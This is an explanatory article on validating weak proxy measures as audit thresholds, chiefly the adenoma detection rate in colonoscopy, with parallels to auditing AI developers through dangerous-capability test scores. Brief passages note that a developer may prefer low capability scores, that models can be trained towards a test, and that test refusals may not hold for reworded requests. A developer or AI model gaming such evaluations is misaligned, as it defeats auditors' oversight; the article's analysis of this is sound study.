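# Weak proxy measures as audit thresholds: validation and gaming

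## What a threshold audit is and why it scores a stand-in measure

An audit checks whether a person, institution or product is doing what it should. Auditors often cannot see the outcome they care about, so they score something they can see, set a threshold, and act on anyone or anything that falls on the wrong side of it. Health services check doctors this way, and some AI developers use a similar method on their own models. The usefulness of such an audit depends on how well the score tracks the outcome, and the connection is often weak.

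The main example is colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. The doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the bowel, then inspects the lining while drawing the tube back, and removes any growths found. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (Jain, Javier and colleagues, 2026) explains that most bowel cancers begin as benign growths called polyps. The adenoma is the most common kind of polyp that can turn into cancer, so a doctor who overlooks one may miss a chance to prevent a cancer. Doctors differ a good deal in how many they overlook. In a 1997 study described in *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (Rex, 2023), patients had two colonoscopies in succession, and individual doctors were found to have missed between 17% and 48% of the adenomas. Rex adds that doctors see only the polyps they find, so a very poor examiner can sincerely believe their work is excellent.

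The obvious measure would be the number of cancers a doctor failed to prevent. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after an examination that found no cancer. Dilly and Kahi (2019), in *Does Increased Adenoma Detection Reduce the Risk of Colorectal Cancer*, restrict the term to cancers that appear before the next recommended examination. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, counted every bowel cancer diagnosed between six months and ten years after the examination. Even with that long window, they found only 712 cancers after 264,972 colonoscopies by 136 doctors in northern California. That is about five per doctor over thirteen years of records, and half were diagnosed more than 39 months after the examination.

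Five expected interval cancers are too few to judge a doctor by. An average doctor who should expect five will have two or fewer by chance about one time in eight, and eight or more about as often. Not every interval cancer reflects on the doctor, either. Dilly and Kahi cite a series of 147 in which 86% traced back to the procedure (a missed growth, an incomplete removal or a badly timed follow-up), while about 13% were fast-growing tumours. The American Gastroenterological Association, in *Strategies to improve quality of screening and surveillance colonoscopy*, suggests that clinics may monitor interval cancers but should report them for the whole unit, where the counts are larger.

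For the individual doctor, auditors use the adenoma detection rate (ADR), which is the share of the doctor's screening colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. A colonoscopy counts as screening if neither symptoms nor earlier findings prompted it. A doctor who performs 300 screening colonoscopies in a year and finds adenomas in 90 has an ADR of 30%, and chance will rarely move that rate by more than about five percentage points. Auditors can calculate the ADR once a pathologist has confirmed the adenomas, years before most of the cancers would appear.

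Rex ranks seven candidate measures by how directly they relate to cancer prevention, with the interval cancer rate at the top and ADR second from the bottom. The measures in between have practical faults. Measuring a doctor's miss rate, for instance, requires examining each patient twice. The measure ranked below ADR, the share of examinations that find any polyp, is easier to collect, but it rewards the removal of harmless growths. ADR was preferred because clinics can collect it and doctors cannot easily inflate it.

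An auditor of an AI developer has a harder version of the same problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define such an audit as one in which outsiders with access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to cover, among other dangers, the use of a model by criminals or hostile states to carry out cyberattacks. The worst harms from such attacks are rare or have not yet happened, and nobody wants to wait for enough of them to compute a rate, so developers and auditors score how many test tasks the model completes. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for severe harm". Colonoscopy researchers could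 eventually check ADR against actual cancers, but an auditor assessing the potential for a catastrophe that has never happened has only an argument about how the capability would lead to it.

### The parts of a threshold audit

Both cases have the same five parts. The target is the outcome the audit exists to protect. The proxy, called a surrogate in medicine, is the measure that auditors score instead of the target. The auditee is the person, institution or AI system under audit. The threshold, or cut-off, is a set value of the proxy, and the consequence is what happens to the auditee when the proxy passes that value.

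| Part | Colonoscopy | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Bowel cancers prevented | Severe harm avoided, such as a large cyberattack |
| Proxy | ADR | Score on tests of a dangerous capability |
| Auditee | The doctor | The model, and through it the developer |
| Threshold | A minimum ADR: 35% in the United States, 25% in Europe | A level of capability that the developer names in advance |
| Consequence | Feedback, retraining, or trouble with accreditation | Extra safeguards or further assessment |

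The more severe the consequence of an audit result, the more auditees will care about the proxy. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that the country's accreditation criteria for screening include the European 25% minimum for adenoma detection rate (ADR). Depending on the audit, either a low or a high score can trigger the consequence. A doctor gets into difficulty by scoring low on ADR, while a developer takes on new duties when its model scores high on a test of dangerous capability, so the developer may have a reason to prefer a low score.

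Much auditing involves no threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff, read governance records and use their judgment. They also expect auditors to define metrics and criteria, and they ask for two protections that apply directly to thresholds: tests should measure what they are supposed to measure under realistic conditions, and developers should not be able to game the criteria.

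### Correlation

The correlation, written $r$, is the usual measure of how closely a proxy and a target move together. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two rise together along a straight line; at −1, one falls along a straight line as the other rises; at 0, there is no straight-line relation. The next example uses five invented doctors. A person-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Doctor | ADR (%) | Interval cancers per 10,000 person-years |
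|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 |
| B | 25 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 8 |
| D | 35 | 6 |
| E | 40 | 7 |

Call the ADR $x$ and the cancer rate $y$. The averages are 30 and 7. For each doctor, take the distance from each average, multiply the two distances, and add up the products; then divide by a term that puts the result on the scale from −1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{-20+10+0-5+0}{\sqrt{250 \times 10}} = -0.3$$

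The negative sign is desirable because it means that more detection goes with fewer cancers, but a correlation of size 0.3 is weak. If the same five cancer rates had fallen in perfect order as ADR rose (9, 8, 7, 6, 5), $r$ would have been −1. When the correlation is weak, a threshold can flag the wrong doctors. A minimum ADR of 30% would flag both doctor A, who has the worst cancer record of the five, and doctor B, who has the best.

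$r$ measures how tightly the points cluster around a line, not how steep the line is. In the example, ten extra points of ADR go with 0.6 fewer cancers per 10,000 person-years on average, and whether that is worth acting on depends on the costs of a cancer and of the audit. Chance variation also pulls $r$ towards zero. With about five cancers per doctor, the cancer rates are so noisy that even a strong underlying link would look weak when plotted doctor by doctor. Corley and colleagues averaged out much of this noise by comparing whole groups of doctors, with each group's patients pooled.

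The meaning of a reported correlation also depends on which two measures it connects. Corley and colleagues report an $r$ of 0.75 between doctors' ADRs on screening examinations and the same doctors' detection rates on patients with symptoms or other warning signs. This is good evidence that ADR reflects something lasting about the doctor, but it is not evidence about cancer, because both numbers are versions of the proxy.

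### Three different questions about a proxy

People who say a proxy "works" may mean that it predicts the outcome in a single case, that it separates good auditees from bad ones, or that raising it improves the target. One of these can be true of a proxy while another is false.

Finding an adenoma during a colonoscopy may reflect good work by the doctor, but the evidence suggests that the patient is at higher risk of cancer than one whose doctor found none, because a bowel that has grown one adenoma is prone to growing more. Jain and colleagues note that people with large or abnormal-looking adenomas are more likely to develop cancer later. In the California data, patients who came for surveillance, mostly because of an earlier examination or a history of polyps, had 8.9 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years, against 5.0 for screening patients. That comparison is rough, since the rates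 are not adjusted for age and some surveillance patients had clean earlier examinations.

The association reverses when doctors are compared instead of patients. Corley and colleagues found that patients of the doctors with the highest ADRs had about half the risk of interval cancer of patients whose doctors had the lowest. This association is across auditees, so it doesn't contradict the patient-level result. An adenoma indicates a higher cancer risk for the patient, but a doctor who finds many over hundreds of similar patients is probably good at detecting them.

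Neither result settles what happens when a doctor's ADR goes up. Part of the link between ADR and cancer risk is direct, because a removed adenoma cannot become a cancer. But ADR may also be a sign of general care. Dilly and Kahi believe that finding and removing tiny polyps, most of which would never have become dangerous, matters mainly as a sign of a thorough examination. A thorough doctor presumably also removes growths completely and looks behind the folds. Patients should benefit if an audit makes a careless doctor more thorough, but if the doctor only hunts for one adenoma per patient and then relaxes, ADR rises without most of the benefit. Because the known association left the effect of raising ADR open, researchers had to study it separately, in *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer*.

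The claim an auditor needs to establish depends on how the audit result will be used. To decide when a particular patient should come back, a clinic needs a prediction for that patient. To steer patients away from the weakest doctors, it needs only an association between ADR and outcomes across doctors, whatever the cause. A programme that pays or pressures every doctor to reach a higher ADR relies on the claim that raising ADR improves outcomes, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

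The same confusion arises with AI tests. A model that fails a test question may not fail with a given user, and models that score high on hacking tests may not be used in more real attacks. A model trained to refuse every dangerous request in a test may still comply when a user words the request differently. Tests before release do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to CADE's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks (*Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*).

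### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell gave the two classic warnings that a proxy will stop working once people act on it. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by measures of the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that it was a throwaway line based on limited observation, although Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, later built a formal model of one case, in which people manipulate the data that a prediction model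 uses. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo record in *Goodhart's Law*. Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at, which is called the proxy here. Campbell drew on the study of social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which he had presented in Hungary in 1974, he argued that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's law thus covers damage to the work itself as well as the loss of information that Goodhart described. Both laws describe a tendency but don't give its size in a particular audit.

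### The order of work

Anyone building a threshold audit should first validate the proxy by testing against data whether it tracks the target well enough for the planned use. The link will often be weak, so they should then judge whether it is strong enough to justify the consequence. Both steps should come before setting the cut-off, working out how auditees might game it, and planning when to check everything again.

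Medicine did not follow this order with ADR. According to Rex, American specialists proposed the measure in 2002 with a cut-off of 20%, just below the average rate at which screening studies had found adenomas, and the first study to tie ADR to interval cancer came out in 2010. The measure turned out to be a good choice, but in 2014 Corley and colleagues still wrote that data to validate the recommended cut-offs were lacking. Rechecking, at least, has since become routine. The average ADR in the United States had climbed to 39% by 2018, and the American minimum has gone up from 25% to 35%.

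## Does the measure track the outcome across those audited?

Corley and colleagues were the first to test the ADR against a large number of cancers. They chose an outcome, linked each auditee's score to it, adjusted for differences between the people served, allowed for clustering, and looked at the shape of the relation. The same steps apply to almost any proxy. Such a study can establish an association across auditees.

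### Testing the ADR against cancers

The researchers counted cancers diagnosed more than six months after the examination as failures, or interval cancers, and treated earlier diagnoses as found by the examination. Of the 712 interval cancers, 255 had already spread to the lymph nodes or further, and 147 were fatal. The researchers analysed each of these two groups separately, because a proxy that predicted only the mild cases would be much less useful. The diagnoses came from cancer registries, over which the doctors had no influence.

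Next the researchers calculated each doctor's ADR from screening examinations and assigned it to that doctor's patients. Screening examinations made up only 18% of the colonoscopies, but the researchers used the rate to predict cancers after colonoscopies of every kind. They excluded doctors with fewer than 300 colonoscopies or fewer than 75 screening examinations, because those doctors' rates would vary too much by chance. That left 136 doctors, with ADRs from 7.4% to 52.5%, and 314,872 colonoscopies. Removing examinations that found a cancer or had under six months of follow-up left 264,972. If a patient had several colonoscopies, the researchers counted a later cancer against the doctor who performed the most recent colonoscopy.

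Doctors see different kinds of patients. One who mostly examines older men will find more adenomas but also see more cancers, which could hide a real benefit of careful work. The researchers therefore adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and the reason for the examination, using Cox regression, which compares how quickly people in different groups are diagnosed while under observation. It produces a hazard ratio, where 1 means the same rate in both groups and 0.5 means half the rate. Before adjustment, the patients of the top fifth of doctors had 4.8 cancers per 10,000 person-years, against 9.8 for the bottom fifth, a ratio of 0.49. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.52, so the measured patient differences explained very little of the gap. The researchers had no data on how clean each patient's bowel was or how much of it the doctor had examined.

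Clustering is easier to overlook. Patients of one doctor share whatever that doctor does well or badly, so 264,972 colonoscopies by 136 doctors carry less information about ADR than the same number by 264,972 doctors would. Ignoring this makes the result look more certain than it is. Corley and colleagues applied a standard correction to the confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. As a rough estimate of its effect, the cancer counts alone would give a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 1.16 for the hazard ratio of the second-lowest fifth of doctors against the lowest, compared with the published interval of 0.70 to 1.23.

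The last step is to see how risk changes along the whole range of scores.

| Fifth of doctors, by ADR | Interval cancers | Cancers per 10,000 person-years, unadjusted | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4–19.1% | 186 | 9.8 | 1 (reference) |
| 19.1–23.9% | 144 | 8.6 | 0.93 (0.70–1.23) |
| 23.9–28.4% | 139 | 8.0 | 0.85 (0.68–1.06) |
| 28.4–33.5% | 167 | 7.0 | 0.70 (0.54–0.91) |
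| 33.5–52.5% | 76 | 4.8 | 0.52 (0.39–0.69) |

The risk of interval cancer fell at each step up in ADR, roughly in a straight line, and the researchers saw no ADR beyond which it stopped falling. When they treated ADR as a continuous number, each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk. These reductions compound, so ten extra points are associated with a risk about 26% lower ($0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$). The typical doctor in the top fifth had an ADR 22 points higher than the typical doctor in the bottom fifth. That difference implies a risk ratio of about 0.51 ($0.97^{22}$), close to the 0.52 the researchers found by comparing the two groups directly.

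Neighbouring groups are hard to tell apart, though. The confidence intervals for the second and third fifths both include 1, so the data do not show that these doctors' patients did better than those of the lowest fifth. On this evidence, an auditor could defend treating a doctor at 15% differently from one at 40%, but would struggle to defend treating a doctor at 18% differently from one at 21%. In absolute terms, the gap between the top and bottom fifths is about one interval cancer in ten years for every 213 colonoscopies.

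The link also appeared within subgroups, as a real one should. The hazard ratio for the top fifth compared with the bottom was 0.43 for cancers diagnosed at an advanced stage and 0.38 for fatal ones. It was 0.43 among women and 0.60 among men, a difference that chance could explain. It was 0.49 in the proximal colon, the part further from the rectum, and 0.55 in the distal part. The link looked stronger for cancers diagnosed within three years (0.40) than for later ones (0.61), although the confidence intervals overlap. A stronger early link would be expected if low-ADR doctors were overlooking growths that were already there.

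### How many outcomes a validation needs

The first study to tie ADR to interval cancer, a Polish one from 2010, had far less data. It covered 186 doctors and 45,026 patients, but only 42 interval cancers. Patients whose doctors had an ADR below 11% had about 11 times the risk of patients whose doctors reached 20% (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 87). An interval that wide suggests that the comparison group had perhaps one cancer. Corley and colleagues point out that only 14% of the Polish doctors had reached 20%.

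The Polish researchers were right about the direction of the link, but their data gave a doubtful picture of its shape. The three groups of doctors below 20% had hazard ratios of 10.9, 10.8 and 12.5, as if risk fell sharply at 20% but was flat below it. The Californian data included 17 times as many cancers and showed risk changing gradually. The precision of a validation depends mostly on the number of bad outcomes, so even a very large number of patients helps little if hardly any of them fall ill.

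Schottinger, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer*, repeated the test with 383 doctors and 619 cancers. Corley and colleagues had calculated each doctor's ADR over their whole study period, so it included some examinations done after the colonoscopies whose outcomes it was supposed to predict. Schottinger and colleagues instead used the ADR from the calendar year before each patient's colonoscopy, which is closer to how an auditor would use it. They again found a 3% lower risk per point. The colonoscopies were new, but the replication is not fully independent, because one of its three health systems had supplied the 2014 data and several researchers worked on both studies.

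The shape of the relation is less settled. *Time to Increase Adenoma Detection Rate Benchmarks for Screening Colonoscopies*, by Lee, a co-author of the replication, reports no clear threshold across eight bands of ADR, but notes that too few doctors scored above 40% to tell whether risk keeps falling there. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, a later Polish study of 789 doctors and 1,873 cancers, found that the relation changes slope at an ADR of 26%, which matters for where to set a cut-off.

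*Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* applies the same test to hospitals, grouping them by ADR. The low-ADR hospitals examined 22.5% of the patients and had 45% of the later interval cancers, while the high-ADR hospitals examined 29% and had 12%. These shares may exaggerate the difference. The programme's average ADR doubled between 2004 and 2019, so patients at high-ADR hospitals may have been examined more recently and had less time to develop cancer. Counting cancers per person-year removes most of that problem, and hospitals with lower ADRs still had higher rates.

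### Measures that track the ADR only loosely

The ADR does not count serrated polyps, which look saw-toothed under the microscope. They are often flat and pale, with vague edges, so doctors easily miss them. They give rise to perhaps 15–30% of bowel cancers in people without an inherited syndrome. In *Serrated polyp detection and risk of interval post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer*, van Toledo, IJspeert and colleagues (2022) tested the share of colonoscopies with at least one serrated polyp in the proximal colon as a measure of how well doctors in the Dutch screening programme find these polyps.

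Across 441 doctors, the correlation between the serrated polyp detection rate and the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 0.59. About a quarter of the doctors were above the median on one measure and below it on the other. A correlation of 0.59 would look poor if a new measure had to match the ADR to be accepted. However, the serrated polyp detection rate also tracked cancer outcomes. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 7% lower risk of interval cancer, and patients of the top fifth of doctors had about a third of the risk of patients of the bottom fifth.

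| Serrated polyp detection | ADR | Doctors | Hazard ratio for interval cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 163 | 1 (reference) |
| Low | High | 58 | 1.79 (1.22–2.63) |
| High | Low | 57 | 1.97 (1.19–3.24) |
| Low | Low | 163 | 2.55 (1.89–3.45) |

An audit that looked only at ADR, with a cut-off at the median, would pass 221 of these doctors. Patients of 58 of them (about one in four) had a 79% higher risk than patients of the other 163. An audit of serrated polyps alone would likewise pass 57 other doctors whose patients had a higher risk. A "low" ADR here means low relative to the other doctors in the group. The median was 66.3%, because every patient had already tested positive for blood in the stool, and the programme required an ADR of at least 30% from every doctor it accredited.

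The four groups do not separate the two measures completely. Doctors with low serrated polyp detection probably have lower ADRs even within the high-ADR half, so some of the 1.79 may be due to ADR. A single regression with both rates would have dealt with this. van Toledo and colleagues argue that the correlation between the rates would hamper such a model. That is not a strong reason, since a correlation of 0.59 would widen the uncertainty on each rate's effect by only about a quarter. Their definition of an interval cancer also depended partly on the doctor, because the interval ended at the return date the doctor had recommended. A doctor who called patients back early therefore left less time for a cancer to count.

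Even with those doubts, the Dutch results are good evidence that a measure can be worth auditing when it agrees only moderately with the accepted one. A perfect correlation with the ADR would have made it redundant. But a low correlation alone doesn't make a measure useful. At a university hospital in Chicago, Love, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of quality performance metrics in screening and surveillance colonoscopy*, measured the number of adenomas found per examination that found any. In surveillance colonoscopies, its correlation with the ADR was only 0.21, and they suggest that it may therefore carry additional information about the doctor. It may, but the low correlation doesn't show that it does, because random numbers would also correlate weakly with the ADR.

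Outcome data are needed to tell whether a measure carries useful information or noise. *Comparison of Quality Measures for Detection of Neoplasia at Screening Colonoscopy* (2023) scored 262 doctors in Poland on five measures and linked the scores to 395 later cancers. Adenomas per positive examination, which barely tracked the ADR in Chicago, did predict cancer in Poland. Patients of the doctors who scored highest on this measure had a hazard ratio of 0.54 (0.35–0.83) compared with patients of those who scored lowest.

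In the Polish data, the ADR predicted cancer better than the advanced adenoma rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one advanced adenoma. Advanced adenomas are large or look more abnormal under the microscope, and they are nearer to becoming cancer than small ones, so the opposite result would have been a reasonable guess. The comparison measured how often each rate would correctly pick which of two patients developed cancer first, where guessing scores 50%. The ADR scored 63.4% and the advanced adenoma rate 59.7%. One possible explanation is that large growths are hard to miss, so finding them is weaker evidence of how carefully a doctor looks. Advanced adenomas are also rarer, which makes the rate noisier.

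### When a new measure may only repeat the old one

A measure can predict the outcome merely because it correlates with one that auditors already use, such as the ADR. In *Sessile Serrated Lesion Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk and Mortality*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 50 doctors in another northern Californian health system by the share of their screening colonoscopies that found a sessile serrated lesion, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. They linked 328,416 colonoscopies to 562 later cancers. Patients of the top quarter of doctors had a 31% lower risk of cancer than patients of the bottom quarter (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.50–0.94). The researchers concluded that the rate should be a quality measure, which is plausible, and that its link with cancer is independent of the ADR, which their data do not establish.

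The researchers split the data at an ADR of 35% to test for independence. Above that level the hazard ratio for serrated lesion detection was 0.99 (0.96–1.02), and at or below it 0.97 (0.86–1.09). Neither is distinguishable from no association. The researchers rely on the two ratios not differing significantly, but the ratios could also be similar because there is no association in either group. The split does not disprove independence either, because the lower group was small. Three-quarters of the doctors had an ADR above 38%, which leaves at most a dozen at or below 35%.

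They also adjusted for whether the doctor had removed an adenoma from the patient. This accounts for the patient's own tendency to grow adenomas, but not for the doctor's ADR.

Huang and colleagues found no association between the ADR and later cancer among screening and surveillance colonoscopies, which made up 72% of the total and are the ones a screening programme would most want to audit. The overall association came from diagnostic colonoscopies, where the hazard ratio for the top quarter of doctors was 0.53 (0.35–0.81). In the earlier Californian study, however, the ADR predicted cancer about equally well after all three kinds of colonoscopy.

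Some of the apparent difference between doctors could also be due to when the examinations took place. The researchers calculated the scores from 2015 to 2021 and applied them to colonoscopies going back to 2000. Their totals give an average follow-up of 8.2 years after examinations by the bottom quarter of doctors and 5.4 years after those by the top quarter, so the bottom quarter's examinations were older on average. Equipment and bowel preparation improved over those years, and the researchers did not adjust for the year of the examination.

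A useful check in any validation is to look at an outcome the proxy should hardly affect, and one of their results allows this. Even after adjustment, deaths from all causes were 12% lower among patients of doctors in the third quarter than among patients of those in the bottom quarter. Bowel cancer caused only 64 of the 12,465 deaths, so finding more serrated lesions cannot explain this difference. The bottom quarter's patients were probably less healthy in ways the adjustments missed, which may also explain some of the gap in cancers.

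Other studies also support auditing serrated lesions, and the Dutch evidence is stronger. Anderson (2026) reviews a study from the New Hampshire colonoscopy registry, which Anderson co-wrote, and reports that patients of doctors with higher detection rates had a lower cancer risk. That study calculated detection rates from all examinations.

### Validating one proxy against another

A clinic can calculate the polyp detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds any polyp, from the doctor's own report on the same day because it doesn't require a pathologist. Most studies supporting the measure compare it with the adenoma detection rate (ADR) rather than with cancer outcomes.

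Some of this evidence is very thin. Groza, Ungureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators*, report a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two rates, but from only five doctors. With five, a correlation of 0.90 means that the two rankings are identical except for one swap between neighbours. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in twelve. Love and colleagues found a correlation of 0.956 in surveillance colonoscopies, but at a single centre.

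*Overall Polyp Detection Rate as a Surrogate Measure for Screening Efficacy* (Aloysius, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study, covering 298,920 colonoscopies by 421 doctors, but it had no data on later cancers and so could not test whether the measure tracks screening efficacy. It mainly found a correlation above 0.85 between doctors' polyp detection rates in all examinations and their rates in screening examinations. This is useful for clinics that cannot separate screening examinations from others, but both rates are versions of the same proxy. The study had pathology results for 36% of the polyps and could check the measure against the ADR for only 46 doctors.

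The adenoma detection rate (ADR) and the polyp detection rate are also bound to correlate to some extent, because every adenoma is a polyp. Any examination that counts towards a doctor's ADR also counts towards their polyp detection rate. A high correlation partly reflects this overlap, which is not evidence that the extra polyps matter to patients.

Corley and colleagues mention two earlier studies that tested doctors' polyp removal rates directly against cancer, each with three years of follow-up. One linked higher rates to fewer interval cancers, and the other did so only for cancers in the proximal colon. The larger Polish comparison clearly supported the measure. The hazard ratio between the top and bottom groups of doctors was 0.35 (0.24–0.51) for polyp detection and 0.41 (0.25–0.66) for the ADR, so polyp detection predicted cancer about as well as the ADR in those data. However, the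 colonoscopies date from 2000 to 2011, before software began to highlight possible polyps on the screen, and the result is reliable only if doctors do not pad their polyp counts.

### Chains of proxies

Without the Polish data, the argument for polyp detection would have been that it tracks the ADR and the ADR tracks cancers prevented, so polyp detection must track cancers prevented. This inference can fail even when both correlations are real.

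Let $a$ be the correlation between the first proxy and the second, $b$ the correlation between the second proxy and the target, and $c$ the correlation between the first proxy and the target. If all three come from the same auditees, $c$ can lie anywhere in this range:

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

When $a$ and $b$ are positive, the lower limit is above zero only if $ab$ is larger than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling $a^2b^2$ gives the condition $a^2 + b^2 > 1$. Two links of 0.6 fail this condition because their squares sum to 0.72. The correlation from end to end could then be anywhere from $0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28$ to 1. If it were negative, auditees with better scores would tend to have worse outcomes.

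A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two measures, so a correlation of 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. A correlation of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees. If one measure is 53 degrees from a second, and the second is 53 degrees from a third, the first and third can be as much as 106 degrees apart. That is more than a right angle, so their correlation can be negative.

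For this to happen among doctors, the part of polyp detection unrelated to the ADR would have to harm patients. Suppose some doctors raise their polyp counts by removing harmless growths near the rectum, then hurry through the rest of the bowel to make up the time. Let $W$ measure this habit, and suppose it is uncorrelated with the ADR. If every quantity is standardized, polyp detection could equal $0.6 \times \text{ADR} + 0.8 \times W$, and protection from cancer could equal $0.6 \times \text{ADR} - 0.8 \times W$. Both would correlate at 0.6 with the ADR but at −0.28 with each other.

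That is the worst case. If the leftover parts of the two measures are unrelated, $c$ is $ab$, or 0.36 here. This is a sensible first guess when nothing else is known, but correlations with the ADR give no information about whether the leftover parts are related.

A very strong first link makes the guarantee easier to get. With the correlation of 0.956 that Love and colleagues found, the ADR's own correlation with cancers prevented would need to exceed only about 0.29. That minimum rises to 0.44 with a first correlation of 0.90, and to 0.81 with the Dutch figure of 0.59 for serrated polyps. These thresholds are hard to check because the cancer studies report hazard ratios rather than correlations, and individual doctors have too few interval cancers for a reliable correlation.

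Each further link weakens the guarantee of a positive association. Suppose a clinic uses polyp detection in all examinations as a proxy for polyp detection in screening examinations, with a correlation of 0.85, and uses that as a proxy for the ADR, with a correlation of 0.90. Although both correlations are strong, the correlation between the clinic's measure and the ADR could be as low as 0.54. The ADR's correlation with cancers prevented would then have to exceed 0.84 to guarantee that the clinic's measure correlates positively with cancers prevented.

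## Does raising the measure improve the outcome?

The evidence so far compares doctors whose ADRs already differed, so it doesn't show how raising a doctor's ADR through an audit affects later cancers. The standard warning against assuming a benefit comes from heart medicine, where treating a proxy that predicted death increased deaths.

### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats starting in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. Suppressing the extra beats seemed an obvious way to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, based on their effect on heart rhythm (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*).

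The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether patients on drugs that suppress extra heartbeats lived longer. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a design that favoured the drugs. The researchers first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs, then randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo, or one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm and cardiac arrests that patients survived totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo, so the drugs increased the events they were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they later stopped a second trial, of the third drug, partly because it caused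 excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks.

The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reproduces the final results, in which non-fatal heart problems were equally common in both groups. These milder side effects therefore gave no warning of the deaths, which the researchers could not explain.

The association between extra heartbeats and death can mislead in two ways. The extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, in which case drugs that suppress them would be useless because the damage would remain. For the drugs to kill, they must also have harmed patients in some other way.

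In an audit, whatever the auditee does to raise its score is the equivalent of the drug. A doctor can raise ADR by looking longer, taking a course or switching on software, just as a developer can raise a model's score by training it towards the test. The doctor's methods are different treatments, so evidence that one prevents cancers may not apply to the others.

### What statisticians require of a surrogate

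Since CAST, drug researchers have been warier of surrogate endpoints, which is their name for proxies in trials. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the proxy and $T$ for the target. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of "no effect on $S$" is also a valid test of "no effect on $T$". Buyse and colleagues set out the four criteria for checking this, where $f$ stands for a probability distribution and the bar means "given":

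$$f(S\mid Z)\neq f(S) \qquad f(T\mid Z)\neq f(T) \qquad f(T\mid S)\neq f(T) \qquad f(T\mid S,Z)=f(T\mid S)$$

The four conditions are that the treatment changes the proxy, the treatment changes the target, the proxy predicts the target, and, once the proxy is known, the treatment gives no further information about the target. Studies linking ADR to cancer across doctors bear only on the third. The fourth is the most demanding because it requires the treatment to affect the target entirely through the proxy. It failed badly in CAST, where the drugs improved the proxy but the patients taking them did worse.

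The criteria are awkward to apply. They require researchers to show that the treatment affects the target, but researchers usually want a surrogate because they can't yet show this. The final equation must also show no remaining effect of treatment, and a small trial may miss a remaining effect merely because it is small.

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the effect the proxy accounts for. If $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the target and $\beta_S$ is what remains of that effect after adjusting for the proxy, the proportion explained is

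$$PE = 1-\frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

For a perfect proxy, the proportion explained would be 1. Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, using time until the disease progressed as a proxy for survival. The treatment effect on survival was 0.149 on a logarithmic scale and −0.051 after adjustment for the proxy, so the proportion explained was 1.34, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.95. In a trial of a treatment for age-related vision loss, with vision at six months as a proxy for vision at one year, the proportion was 0.61, with an interval from −0.19 to 1.41, so the proxy could explain none of the effect or all of it. The calculation is unreliable because it divides by $\beta$, the treatment's effect on the final outcome, which is often small and uncertain in the cases where people want a proxy.

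In 1998, Buyse and Molenberghs replaced the proportion explained with two numbers. One is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the target divided by its effect on the proxy. The other is the correlation between proxy and target among patients who received the same treatment. In the ovarian cancer trials, the relative effect was $0.149/0.228 = 0.65$ and the correlation was 0.94. The relative effect is useful for prediction only if it stays the same from one trial to the next, which a single trial cannot show.

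### Patients within a trial, and effects across trials

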